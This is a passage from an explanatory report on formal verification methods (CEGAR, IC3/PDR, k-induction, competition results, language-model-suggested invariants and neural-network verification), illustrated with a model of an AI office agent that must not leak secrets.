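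A finite bound may keep a search from running forever but still leave it long. Rümmer and Subotić give the example of a program that sets i to 0 and x to j, then adds 1 to both until i reaches 50. If j was 0, x must be at least 50 at the end. A refinement procedure that learns "i = 0", then "i = 1", rules out only one possible number of loop iterations at a time. The relation x = i + j holds after every iteration, so it covers them all at once.

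No algorithm can always avoid this problem. Henzinger and colleagues proved that it is undecidable whether a given C program has any finite set of predicates sufficient to verify a given property. They also gave conditions under which lazy abstraction terminates. Some well-studied classes of infinite systems, such as automata with real-valued clocks, meet these conditions.

Cimatti and colleagues proved that their algorithm will finish and report "safe" if its set of predicates ever becomes sufficient for a proof. On a safe system, it can therefore fail only if it never finds sufficient predicates. Beyer, Henzinger and Théoduloz (2006) point out in *Lazy Shape Analysis* that the loop may also get stuck when it identifies a path as spurious but finds no suitable new predicate to remove it.

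## How does IC3 build a proof one clause at a time?

IC3 builds the inductive invariant directly on the original system, one clause at a time, whereas CEGAR simplifies the system and then restores detail until a proof succeeds. Bradley (2011), in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*, compared this to the way people write proofs. They rarely think of a complete invariant at once, and instead prove a series of small lemmas, each relying on earlier ones. In the same year, Een, Mishchenko and Brayton published a simpler and faster version in *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability*, which gave the method its second name, PDR.

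### Facts that hold for a limited number of steps

An earlier algorithm of Bradley's searched for clauses that were inductive on their own, and it had difficulty when no such clause excluded the dangerous state it was trying to rule out. Somenzi and Bradley give a two-bit example in *IC3*. The system starts in state 00 and stays there. Among the states it never reaches, 01 leads to 10, and 10 leads to the forbidden state 11.

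A proof has to exclude 10, because the system can go from 10 to 11 in one step. A clause that excludes 10 can contain only the conditions "the first bit is 0" and "the second bit is 1". The second condition is false at the start, so it cannot form an inductive clause by itself. Any clause that includes the first condition admits 01, from which the system can reach 10 in one step. So no inductive clause excludes 10, even though the system can never reach it from the start.

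IC3 accepts a weaker fact. "The first bit is 0" is certainly true after one step from the start, so IC3 records it for that step and tries to extend it later. It keeps these records in a sequence of frames F₀, F₁, …, F_k, each a set of states, which satisfy four conditions:

$$F_0 = I, \qquad F_i \Rightarrow F_{i+1}, \qquad F_i \wedge T \Rightarrow F_{i+1}', \qquad F_i \Rightarrow P.$$

F₀ is the set of starting states, each frame lies inside the next, every step from one frame lands in the next, and no frame contains a forbidden state. Fᵢ therefore contains every state the system can reach within i steps. It may also contain many others, so IC3 never has to compute the reachable states exactly.

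A clause c is inductive relative to a frame F if it holds at the start and the solver finds no solution to

$$F \wedge c \wedge T \wedge \neg c'.$$

A solution would be a step from a state that satisfies both F and c to a state that violates c. Ordinary consecution covers every state that satisfies c, so restricting the check to states that also satisfy F makes it easier to pass. If c passes relative to Fᵢ, IC3 can add it to Fᵢ₊₁. It can also add c to all earlier frames, because they lie inside Fᵢ and c therefore passes relative to them too.

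### The run on the office agent

IC3 first checks that no run of zero or one step leaks a secret. It then sets F₁ to "b is 0" and looks for a state in F₁ that can step into the forbidden outcome. The solver returns s = 1, g = 0, b = 0 with the action send, the same counterexample to induction as before.

Next, IC3 tries to block this state. The clause "s = 0 or g = 1 or b = 1" excludes only this state. It passes relative to F₁ if no other state with b = 0 leads to the blocked state. None does, because read_secret closes the gate, redact removes the secret, and sending with a secret in context sets b to 1.

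The clause is correct but excludes only one combination of the bits. IC3 therefore generalises it by dropping conditions and repeating the check each time. A shorter clause is harder to satisfy, so it excludes more states.

| Condition dropped | Clause that remains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | s = 0 or g = 1 | passes |
| b = 1 and g = 1 | s = 0 | fails, because read_secret sets s to 1 |
| b = 1 and s = 0 | g = 1 | fails, because the gate is open at the start |

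After IC3 adds "s = 0 or g = 1" to F₁, no state in F₁ can reach the forbidden outcome in one step. IC3 then opens a new frame, F₂, which at first contains only "b is 0", and tries to push the new clause forward into it. Every step from F₁ leads to a state that satisfies the clause, so IC3 adds it to F₂ too.

F₁ and F₂ are now the same, so IC3 stops. Every step from F₁ lands in F₂, and therefore stays in F₁. F₁ also contains the starting states and no forbidden ones, so it is an inductive invariant. It has the same two clauses as before: b is 0, and s implies g.

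The run took about ten solver queries. CEGAR produced the tighter condition "b = 0 and s = g" because its search described which groups the agent could reach. IC3's invariant is looser because IC3 excluded only states that could have broken the proof.

### Working backwards through predecessors

The dangerous state of the office agent was easy to block because it had no predecessors. In the two-bit system, IC3 can exclude 10 from F₁ with the clause "the first bit is 0", but it cannot push that clause to F₂, because 01 is still in F₁ and leads to 10. IC3 therefore tries to block 01 next. No other state leads to 01, so IC3 learns a clause that excludes it from both frames. After that, nothing in F₁ leads to 10, so IC3 can push "the first bit is 0" to F₂, and the two frames are identical.

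If the chain of predecessors leads back to a starting state, the property is false and the chain is a run that violates it. For example, if a programmer deletes the condition g = 0 from send, a state with a secret in context and the gate closed becomes dangerous, and read_secret leads to it from a starting state. IC3 cannot block that state, so it reports the leak as read_secret followed by send.

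Een and colleagues use the term "proof obligation" for a state that IC3 still has to block, together with its frame. IC3 takes the obligation with the lowest frame number first because, as Bradley explains, the frame number is an estimate of how close a state is to the start. IC3 therefore works first on the states that seem closest. This order also prevents it from looping when states lead to one another.

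After IC3 blocks a state in one frame, it tries to block the same state in later frames, which allows it to find violations that take many more steps than it has frames. This may help explain why PDR found the overflow in Goldberg and colleagues' 18-bit counter, while bounded model checking could not finish the 14-bit one.

The algorithm always terminates on a finite system, because each frame contains at least one more state than the frame before it unless the two are equal, and the number of states is finite. For n bits, this gives an upper bound of about 2ⁿ frames. Een and colleagues remark that this bound does not explain why the method works well in practice. On the benchmarks Bradley details, IC3 needed between 6 and 119 frames.

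### Small queries and long formulas

Each IC3 query concerns a single step. Bounded model checking writes out an entire run as one formula:

$$I(x_0) \wedge T(x_0, x_1) \wedge \dots \wedge T(x_{k-1}, x_k) \wedge \neg P(x_k).$$

Bounded model checking searches for a run of k steps that ends in the forbidden outcome, and it needs a separate copy of the variables for every state in the run. The office agent has 23 bits, including the counter and the notes field, and some of its reachable states are 1,000 steps from the start. To prove the agent safe, bounded model checking would have to cover runs of that length, which takes 1,001 copies, or about 23,000 bits. Each IC3 query uses at most two copies, or 46 bits.

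A related method, k-induction, can prove safety without covering the longest runs. It assumes that the property has held in k consecutive states and checks that it holds in the next:

$$P(x_0) \wedge T(x_0, x_1) \wedge \dots \wedge P(x_{k-1}) \wedge T(x_{k-1}, x_k) \Rightarrow P(x_k).$$

Bounded model checking covers the first steps of the run separately. Ordinary induction is k-induction with k = 1, and it fails for the office agent. The proof succeeds with k = 2 because the only state that could cause a leak has no predecessor.

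A small change to the agent can make k-induction fail. Suppose the agent gains a harmless action, "wait", that changes none of the three bits. k-induction must then consider runs that stay in the unreachable state s = 1, g = 0, b = 0 for any number of steps before sending, so no value of k is enough. Excluding runs that repeat a state restores the proof in principle, but the counter and the notes field give that state a million different versions, so k would have to exceed a million. IC3's clause "s = 0 or g = 1" still works without modification. An engineer could make k-induction work here by deleting the two irrelevant variables, but that isn't possible when such variables can affect the property.

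IC3 keeps each query small but needs a great many of them. On one of Bradley's benchmarks, it made 753,335 queries in 178 seconds and finished with a proof of 1,723 clauses. The queries were so easy that he used an outdated SAT solver, which he chose because it could add and remove clauses quickly.

Een and colleagues suggest the small queries also lead to better facts. A solver working on a long formula may combine details from any of its steps, and what it learns may not generalise. IC3 adds a new fact about an earlier step only after showing that the current frame is too weak without it.

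Unrolling runs into long formulas is still useful. *Interpolating Property Directed Reachability* (Vizel and Gurfinkel, 2014) describes methods with and without unrolling as having different strengths, and Bradley acknowledges that bounded model checking often finds bugs faster. The competition version of rIC3, by Su and colleagues, combines the two approaches by running 16 threads in parallel: 11 for variants of IC3, four for bounded model checking and one for k-induction.

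### Why generalisation decides performance

In the 23-bit description of the office agent, a dangerous state includes a particular step count and note. A clause that excluded only this state would leave 999,999 others with the same s, g and b. To exclude those too, generalisation has to remove the conditions on the step counter and the notes field. Een and colleagues found that removing conditions took about 80% of their program's running time.

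Een and colleagues made this work easier with ternary simulation, which uses a third value, X, for "unknown". Before blocking a state, their program sets one of the state's bits to X and simulates the step towards the forbidden outcome. If the step still leads there, the bit is irrelevant. For the office agent, the send action sets b to "b or s". With s = 1 the result is 1 even if b is unknown, and the counter and the notes field don't affect it. Only s = 1 and g = 0 remain, which already gives the clause "s = 0 or g = 1". On a set of hard industrial problems, the program solved 38 with ternary simulation and 11 without it.

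Relative induction also helps, because when you prove that a clause holds after a step, you can assume it held before the step. When Een and colleagues removed this assumption, they solved 704 competition problems instead of 723. Bradley tried a faster but weaker form of generalisation and solved 28 fewer safe benchmarks and three fewer unsafe ones.

IC3 assumes a clause holds before a step when it checks that the clause holds afterward, so the order in which it drops conditions also matters. Suppose the dangerous state of the office agent has a step count of 417, and IC3 tries to drop the condition on b before the one on the counter. The check fails because a send leads from s = 1, g = 0, b = 0 at step 416, which the shorter clause allows, to s = 1, g = 0, b = 1 at step 417, which it is supposed to exclude. If IC3 drops the counter first, the clause it tries when dropping b also excludes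 the state at step 416, so the check succeeds.

The state at step 416 is a counterexample to generalisation (CTG), a state that prevents IC3 from shortening a clause. Standard IC3 puts condition b back and moves on. But the agent can never reach this state either, so a version of IC3 that handles CTGs tries to block it, then tries again to drop b. Su and colleagues' extended version also tries to block the CTG's predecessors, and those states' predecessors in turn.

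All this effort can take more time than it saves. Een and colleagues gained nothing from a more thorough search for conditions to drop. *Extended CTG Generalization and Dynamic Adjustment of Generalization Strategies in IC3* (2025) therefore proposes starting with the faster method and putting more effort into states that IC3 repeatedly fails to block. In Su and colleagues' tests, this adjustment raised the number of solved problems from 590 to 606 out of 840. *A-IC3* (2026) uses learning to choose among four levels of effort during the run.

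Even perfect generalisation cannot help if every useful clause is long, as in the parity example. Internal signals, such as whether two bits differ, can shorten such clauses by replacing a combination of several conditions with one. But IC3 has to treat each signal as an extra state bit, which helps explain why Su and colleagues' tool solved 564 problems with internal signals and 606 without them.

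Another explanation for IC3's efficiency, given in *Partial Quantifier Elimination And Property Generation* (2023), is that the property is often nearly inductive to begin with. IC3 then needs to add only a few clauses, like the single one missing from the office agent's proof.

### Numbers

A tool layer that enforces a spending limit has to add and compare amounts. IC3 can treat each amount as a row of bits, but *Leveraging Datapath Propagation in IC3 for Hardware Model Checking* (Fan and He, 2023) notes that IC3's performance degrades rapidly as the number of bits grows. With unbounded integers, excluding states one at a time may never end, because blocking x = −1, y = 1 still leaves x = −2, y = 1, and so on.

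Cimatti and colleagues solve this by combining IC3 with the predicates of CEGAR. Their frames and clauses contain only predicates, which IC3 handles as if they were bits. Writing X ≈ Y for "X and Y agree on every predicate", the relative induction query becomes

$$F(X) \wedge c(X) \wedge (X \approx Y) \wedge T(Y, Y') \wedge (Y' \approx X') \wedge \neg c(X').$$

The formula allows jumps between agreeing states both before and after a real step. If c cannot be broken even with these jumps, no real step can break it.

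Bradley's example, in which each step adds 1 to x and the old x to y, shows the two methods working together. The starting condition and the property supply the predicates "x = 1", "y = 1" and "y ≥ 1". After one real step, x and y are both 2. The state x = −5, y = 2 gives all three predicates the same truth values, so the abstraction allows a jump to it. The next step makes y equal to −3, which violates the property. This path is spurious because no real run follows it. The interpolant "x ≥ 0" rules it out. Once "x ≥ 0" is added as a predicate, IC3 learns it as a clause and completes the proof.

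A new predicate only divides existing groups, so it can remove abstract steps but never add any. Every clause IC3 has learned therefore remains valid, and the search continues from where it was. Cimatti and colleagues' program solved 150 of more than 200 software problems with fixed-width numbers, while the best bit-level tool solved 120. But the advantage depends on the problems. In Su and colleagues' hardware tests, another implementation of the same idea solved 311 problems, about half as many as their own bit-level tool.

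Fan and He start from a different abstraction, which replaces operations such as addition with unknown functions. Solvers handle these quickly, but the abstraction loses even elementary arithmetic. In their example, two 2-bit numbers, x and y, start at 0 and must satisfy y ≤ x. The first false alarm occurs because the abstraction allows 0 ≤ 0 to be false, and the proof needs six refinements. Fan and He's tool reduces such alarms by computing the actual result when an operation's inputs are known constants. It needed 29.5% fewer refinements than the tool they built it on.

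### A proof that another program can check

When IC3 reports "safe", it can also output its final frame F as a certificate, which is evidence that another program can check without repeating the search. The checker only has to use a solver to test whether F passes the three checks for an inductive invariant. For the office agent, the certificate is the two-clause invariant, which a person can check by hand. When IC3 reports "unsafe", the certificate is the run that violates the property, and the checker replays it.

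A programming error in IC3 could produce a false "safe" result without anyone noticing. Su and colleagues' tool has more than 10,000 lines of code, including its own SAT solver and many shortcuts for speed, so they passed all its results through a separate checker called Certifaiger. The user still has to trust the checker and its solver, but not the heuristics that found the invariant. The check has to use the original description of the system, because model checkers often simplify a design before they start, and that step could introduce an error.

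Such a check does not depend on where a clause came from, so even an unreliable source can propose one. In *CIll* (2026), a language model proposes invariants in response to counterexamples to induction. *Agentic-IC3* (2026) accepts a proposed lemma only if it holds at the start and passes the relative induction check, so a wrong suggestion wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof.

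## How far have these methods scaled in hardware and software?

The number of states in a system does not reliably predict whether CEGAR or IC3 will finish. PDR ran for almost an hour on a buffer with 16 cells, yet Blast could handle C programs of more than 130,000 lines. Public competitions provide the best evidence of what these methods can do, since the organisers run many tools on the same tasks under the same limits.

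### Circuits, with an hour for each

The Hardware Model Checking Competition began in 2007, and *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports the results of its 13th edition. In the bit-level safety track, each task was a circuit with one forbidden outcome, and each tool had an hour per task, with 16 cores and up to 120 GB of memory. The winner, rIC3, is the tool by Su and colleagues that relies mainly on IC3. It solved 274 of the 330 tasks (83%), proving 175 circuits safe and finding a run that reaches the forbidden outcome in the other 99.

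The organisers chose these tasks to be difficult. They started with 20,532 and removed 5,412 that every entrant solved within 10 seconds. They sorted the rest into 12 families by submitter and year, then drew tasks at random with a cap on the number from each family. The 83% is therefore the success rate on problems that separate good tools from weaker ones. The competition doesn't measure success on everyday designs, which could be higher.

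Many designs also contain arrays, tables of values such as a memory. A tool like rIC3 treats everything as single bits, so a memory with a million 32-bit cells would become 32 million state bits. Su and colleagues state that their tool cannot handle such designs at all. Pono, from Stanford University, did best in the separate track for arrays. It solved 165 of 310 tasks (53%), with 110 proofs and 55 faults, including 45 tasks that no other entrant solved. This weakness matters for agents because an array is the most natural way to describe a tool layer that keeps a list of approved recipients or pending payments.

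Su and colleagues' own tests give a sense of progress since IC3 first appeared. They ran each tool on 840 tasks from three competitions, with one processor thread, 32 GB of memory and an hour per task. rIC3 solved 606, while IC3ref, the reference version by IC3's inventor, solved 486. When they replaced rIC3's specialised SAT solver with a general-purpose one, the total fell to 564, so the solver accounts for about a third of the gap. Two tools whose algorithms differ substantially from the original IC3 solved 29 and 22 tasks that no other tested tool could, which is one reason competition entries run several methods in parallel.

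There is less evidence from industry. Su and colleagues' example of IC3's use on industrial designs is a 2019 study in which Goel and Sakallah ran six IC3-based tools on public circuits and on proprietary ones from industry. The best tool, which treats numbers as whole values and abstracts away some of their details, did especially well on the large industrial designs. In the 2025 competition, rIC3 won the track for designs described with whole values by first converting those values to bits. Which approach works better evidently depends on the designs.

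The competition usually takes place at the Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design conference. *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design*, edited by Dutertre and Könighofer (2026), contains no report on a 2026 competition, so the 2025 results appear to be the latest.

### How the competition checks a proof

In the bit-level safety track, an answer counts only if a separate program can confirm it. If every tool ran plain IC3 on the original circuit, IC3's final invariant would be enough for a proof, but many tools simplify the circuit first or use other methods. The organisers therefore ask for a witness circuit, a second circuit, with its own safety property, that stands in for the original.

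Suppose the original has starting states I, steps T and safe states P, and the witness has Î, T̂ and P̂. Let K be the state bits that the two circuits share, and let a subscript K restrict a formula to those bits. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, give five conditions. Leaving out the additions for circuits with restricted inputs, these are:

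$$I_K \Rightarrow \hat I_K, \qquad T_K \Rightarrow \hat T_K, \qquad \hat P \Rightarrow P, \qquad \hat I \Rightarrow \hat P, \qquad \hat P \wedge \hat T \Rightarrow \hat P'.$$

The first two conditions ensure that every run of the original has a counterpart in the witness. The third ensures that any state that is safe in the witness is also safe in the original. The last two show that P̂ is an inductive invariant of the witness. A SAT solver checks each condition separately, and a quick extra test checks that the witness's starting values have no circular dependencies.

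For the office agent, the witness could keep only s, g and b, with their rules unchanged, and drop the 20 bits of the step counter and the notes field. The witness's property P̂ would be the agent's two-clause invariant.

In the 2024 competition, more than 80% of witnesses were less than twice the size of the original circuit. In one extreme case, a tool called Supercar produced a witness of more than 7 million gates for a counter with fewer than 2,000. Checking that witness still took less than 15 minutes, 30% less time than Supercar had needed to find it. Checking all of rIC3's answers added 34% to its total running time.

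These checks catch errors. Of the 1,536 certificates that tools produced in 2024, 44 were invalid, including eight for supposed faults in circuits that other tools had proved safe. When the organisers tested the tools on randomly generated circuits before the competition, every tool at first produced invalid certificates. In the bit-level tracks in 2025, 9 of the 992 certificates for proofs were incorrect, as were 23 of the 833 runs showing faults. Checking them took 33 hours, compared with 900 hours for solving the tasks.

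The array track required certificates only for faults, so no independent program had to confirm Pono's 110 proofs. The organisers plan to require certificates for proofs in a future edition.

### Microsoft's device drivers

The best-known industrial use of CEGAR began around 2000, when Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani started the SLAM project at Microsoft Research. The project targeted device drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware such as disks and printers. Drivers run in the operating system's core, where one mistake can crash the computer. In 2006 Ball and colleagues wrote that driver bugs caused 85% of Windows XP crashes.

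SLAM follows the CEGAR loop. It abstracts a driver's C code into a program that has the same branches and function calls but only true-or-false predicates as variables.

Microsoft built SLAM into a product, Static Driver Verifier (SDV), that driver developers could run without any knowledge of verification. SDV came with more than 60 rules about how a driver may use Windows, such as never releasing a lock it does not hold. It also came with a simplified model of Windows that called the driver's functions. Microsoft's engineers wrote the rules and the model once, then applied them to every driver. By 2006 they had run SDV on more than 100 drivers.

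CEGAR should discard every spurious path, but SLAM sometimes failed to do so because of its approximations or because it ran out of time or memory. In 2010 Ball and colleagues reported that the first version's false-alarm rate was 25.7% on drivers built with the older Windows Driver Model. The second version's rate was under 4% on those drivers and under 0.05% on drivers that used a newer framework. Microsoft then made SDV a required check for its Windows 7 drivers.

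For Windows 8.1, Microsoft replaced SLAM with Corral as the engine of SDV. Corral is based on SMT solvers and, like bounded model checking, explores a program's runs only up to a chosen bound. Microsoft later dropped SDV from its driver kit, starting with the Windows 11 24H2 release. SLAM showed that CEGAR could work on commercial code at scale, but Microsoft eventually preferred tools that look for bugs and give weaker guarantees.

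### C programs, with 15 minutes for each

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) covers a wider range of programs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the 2026 edition, which had 36,402 tasks in C. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. Tools earned two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly identified fault, and lost 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof.

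The table shows the winner in each category.

| Category | Tasks | Winner | Solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program never calls a forbidden function | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 8,053 (56%) | 2 | 0 |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 3,834 (92%) | 0 | 2 |
| Concurrent programs | 3,124 | Deagle | 2,513 (80%) | 1 | 3 |
| No integer overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 6,700 (82%) | 0 | 0 |
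| Termination | 2,146 | PROTON | 1,780 (83%) | 1 | 0 |
| Real software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 1,920 (44%) | 0 | 0 |

The first category most closely matches the question of whether an agent can reach a forbidden outcome. The categories contain different programs, so the percentages can't be used to rank the properties by difficulty. For example, the memory-safety tasks include a suite of small synthetic programs, while the last category draws on software such as Linux drivers and an Intel module that isolates virtual machines from each other.

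The overall winner, Ultimate Automizer, solved 16,550 tasks (45%). CPAchecker solved 21,632 (59%) but came second because the organisers adjust the scores so that small categories count as much as large ones. Automizer did better on termination and concurrency, which are among the smaller categories. Automizer gave seven false alarms and three wrong proofs, while CPAchecker gave four false alarms and no wrong proofs.

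CEGAR is central to both CPAchecker and Automizer. CPAchecker grew out of the work on Blast and also offers many other methods. Automizer works out why a spurious path is impossible and removes every path that fails for the same reason, including paths that repeat a loop more times. This can prevent the endless series of refinements that simple CEGAR may produce.

Approaches other than refinement also succeeded. Goblint and Mopsa use abstract interpretation, which computes what a program can do using kinds of approximation that the tool's designers chose in advance, such as a range for each number. Goblint produced 10,364 correct proofs in 24 hours of processor time, while Automizer produced 11,686 in 200 hours. On real software systems, Mopsa came first with 1,920 solved tasks in 11 hours. CPAchecker solved 1,857 in 28 hours, and neither tool gave a wrong answer. For large programs, then,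 an abstraction that is fast to compute and works often enough can compete with one that adapts to each property. Beyer and Strejček's summary combines the results for large Linux drivers with those for the other real systems, so it doesn't show how well the tools did on those drivers alone.

SV-COMP also asks for evidence that other programs can check, but these checks are less definitive than those for circuits. A proof about a C program usually comes with invariants for the program's loops, and a validator has to verify the program again using them. In the first category, the runner-up, ESBMC-kind, received no points for 2,456 correct answers because no validator confirmed them. The competition doesn't require such evidence for proofs of memory safety, or for programs with arrays, floating-point numbers or concurrency, because the file formats or validators can't yet handle them adequately.

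### What the solved problems have in common

In both fields, the tools work from an exact description of the system, either the circuit file from which the chip will be made or the C source code that the compiler translates. Engineers still have to describe the system's surroundings, as Microsoft did with its model of Windows, but they don't have to guess how the system itself works.

The properties also tend to be local. Whether a driver holds a lock depends on a few branches and variables, even if the driver has thousands of lines of other code. For the same reason, the proof about the office agent could leave out the agent's notes.

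A less obvious advantage is that people designed these systems for other people to understand. A programmer who is confident that a lock is free at some point in the code usually has a reason, which can often be written as a short invariant. SDV's false-alarm rates are consistent with this explanation. The same engine gave far fewer false alarms on drivers that used the newer framework, which took over much of the work each driver had previously done in its own way. This is only suggestive, because the drivers may have differed in other ways.

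None of these advantages guarantees success. The 56 circuits that rIC3 failed to solve also had exact descriptions, as did the 44% of forbidden-function tasks that CPAchecker failed to solve. Arithmetic is one persistent difficulty. Su and colleagues describe rIC3 as relatively inefficient at arithmetic because a sum or product of two numbers becomes a large network of single-bit operations.

The heap, the area of memory from which programs request space as they run, poses a different problem. A list on the heap can grow to any length, so no fixed set of variables can describe it, and an invariant must cover lists of every length.

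Concurrency multiplies the number of possible runs. Two threads that each take 10 steps can interleave in

$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

different orders, and a fault may appear in only one of them. Tools avoid examining each order separately, but the reasoning that lets them do so is hard to get right. The third-placed tool in SV-COMP's concurrency category solved 2,473 tasks, but also gave 44 false alarms and 22 wrong proofs.

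### Invariants from language models

Finding the right invariant takes a kind of insight that language models may be able to supply. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program with a variable x that must never equal 700. The invariant "x > 0" is true but doesn't rule out 700, while "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" does, because 700 is a multiple of 7.

Quokka asks a language model for one such condition, q, and then gives an ordinary verifier two questions. The first is whether q always holds at the chosen point in the program. The second is whether the property holds if the verifier may assume q. There are three possible results:

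- If the answer to both questions is yes, the property holds.
- If the verifier finds a fault even while assuming q, the fault is real, because an assumption can only remove runs and never adds any.
- In all other cases, Quokka gives no answer.

As in *Agentic-IC3*, a wrong suggestion therefore wastes only time, provided the verifier is sound. Suppose a model suggests "g = 1" for the office agent, meaning that the gate is always closed. With that assumption, the verifier could easily prove that nothing leaks. But the gate is open at the start, so the suggestion fails the first question and Quokka discards the proof.

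The suggestion must describe the program's state without changing it. In C, "x == 3" tests whether x is 3, but "x = 3" is an assignment, which sets x to 3. Inserting an assignment would change the program being checked, so Quokka rejects suggestions that contain one.

Wei and colleagues tested nine language models on 866 SV-COMP tasks, with Automizer's core tool as the verifier. The best, GPT-5.2, suggested a correct invariant in 710 cases (82%), compared with 342 for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. With a limit of 60 seconds per task, GPT-5.2's suggestions let the verifier solve 21 tasks that it could not solve alone. With 500 seconds, they added only one. The main benefit was speed, since the verifier could solve almost all the same tasks alone with more time. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which may do better on the tasks that remained.

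Results depend heavily on the programs and on what counts as success. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) reports that language models produced verified invariants in at most 49% of cases, even when they followed guiding instructions.

A good suggestion can also save a great deal of time. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026), which trains small language models for this task, describes a program that divides whole numbers by repeated doubling. The verifier's own invariant listed 18 separate cases, each for particular values of two variables, a and b. The trained model suggested a single equation that covers them all:

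$$a \cdot y = b,$$

where y is the number the program divides by. The time needed for verification fell from 214 seconds to 5.4, including the time the language model took to respond. The list of cases resembles the series "x = 0", "x = 1", "x = 2" that can keep CEGAR running forever, and the equation plays the part of "x ≥ 0".

Language models can also improve the verifier itself. In *IC3-Evolve* (2026), a model proposes small changes to the rules of thumb that guide an IC3 program, such as the order of the steps it tries. The system accepts a change only if an independent checker confirms the certificate for every result in its test runs. The finished program doesn't use a language model, so it needs no extra computation to run one. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the new code is correct on every future circuit, but users can keep checking its certificates.

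### Agents that run verifiers

Verification tools are hard to install and use, and choosing among them takes expertise. In *FM Meets AI*, Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz gave this work to a coding agent, Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6. In instruction files, they told the agent how to look up more than 60 verifiers, choose one by its SV-COMP ranking and run it in an isolated environment.

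In one of their five examples, a user asks whether a C program that handles a linked list is free of memory errors. Without the instructions, the agent looked for an installed verifier, found none, and ran the program with a tool that detects memory errors as they happen. It correctly concluded that the program was safe, but such a test covers only the runs tested. With the instructions, the agent identified the matching SV-COMP category and ran the top-ranked verifier, PredatorHP, which also reported that the program was safe.

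The agent reached a correct result in four of the five examples even without the instructions, so the instructions mainly improved the justification for its answers. They also reduced the cost in the two examples where Beyer and colleagues measured it, from $0.18 to about $0.09 and from $0.61 to $0.45. Five examples with one model are too few to show how reliably agents can do this.

The agent's answers also lacked the independent checks that make language models' suggestions harmless in Quokka. Beyer and colleagues had not yet added a step to validate the verifiers' results. Such validation would be difficult for memory safety because SV-COMP has no supported format for memory-safety proofs.

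In another example, the agent wrote a Java program and the conditions it should satisfy, then had a verifier check the program against them. A mistake in these conditions could do more harm than a wrong invariant, because if they leave out something the user cares about, the verifier may correctly prove that a faulty program satisfies them.

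## What happened when these methods were applied to neural-network policies?

A trained neural network's weights determine its output for every input, so they specify its behavior as exactly as a circuit file specifies a circuit's. But no engineer chose those weights individually, so there may be no short argument that the network never takes a bad action. Researchers have still proved such claims for small networks, first for single decisions and then for whole runs in which the network acts repeatedly.

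### Proving a property of one decision

A question about one decision has the form "for every input in this region, does the output meet this condition?" Take a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

The property to prove is y ≤ 0.6. It is true, because y never exceeds 0.5.

The crudest method tracks the range of each unit. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is too loose because the method ignores that both units depend on the same x.

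Linear bound propagation keeps that connection by enclosing each unit between straight lines. Over this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least (x − 0.5)/2. Therefore

$$y \le \frac{x + 1}{2} - \frac{x - 0.5}{2} = 0.75.$$

The lower line could have any slope from 0 to 1, and here 1/2 gives the best result. In a large network, the tool searches for good slopes by numerical optimisation.

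A bound of 0.75 still doesn't prove the property, so the tool branches, splitting the problem into two cases. If x ≤ 0, both units are off and y = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first unit is on and equals x. Bounding the second unit from below with a line of slope 1 then gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. In both cases y stays within 0.6, which proves the property.

This combination, called branch and bound, is property-directed like CEGAR, because it adds detail only where proving the property requires it. If the property had been y ≤ 0.8, the tool would not have split anything. For ReLU networks, the splitting must eventually end, because the number of on-off patterns is finite and the network is linear within each one.

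### What the competition shows about size

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests tools on such questions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branching and runs on graphics processors. In the main track it proved 1,493 properties and found violations of another 1,082. The table shows its results on six of the sets.

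| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
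| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

ACAS Xu is the closest of these to an agent's policy. Each of its 300-neuron networks takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and outputs a turn advisory. When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu verification problems, some took days to solve, and runs on others never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

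The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 problem. One reason is that the problems cover input regions of very different sizes, and some VGG16 problems let only a single pixel vary. Another is that the team that proposed the transformer problems had removed those that a simpler method could already solve.

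Transformers, the type of network used in language models, are also harder to verify. They multiply activations by one another and use exponentials, so fixing units as on or off does not make the network linear. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one of the usual operations with an easier one.

Verifiers for networks also have bugs. SoundnessBench consists of 50 false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. α,β-CROWN, whose developers also created the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT and CORA reported proofs of 12 and 18 of the properties, respectively, all of which must be wrong. Certificates like those used in the hardware competition would have exposed such errors, but VNN-COMP does not yet require them for proofs. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

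### CEGAR on the network itself

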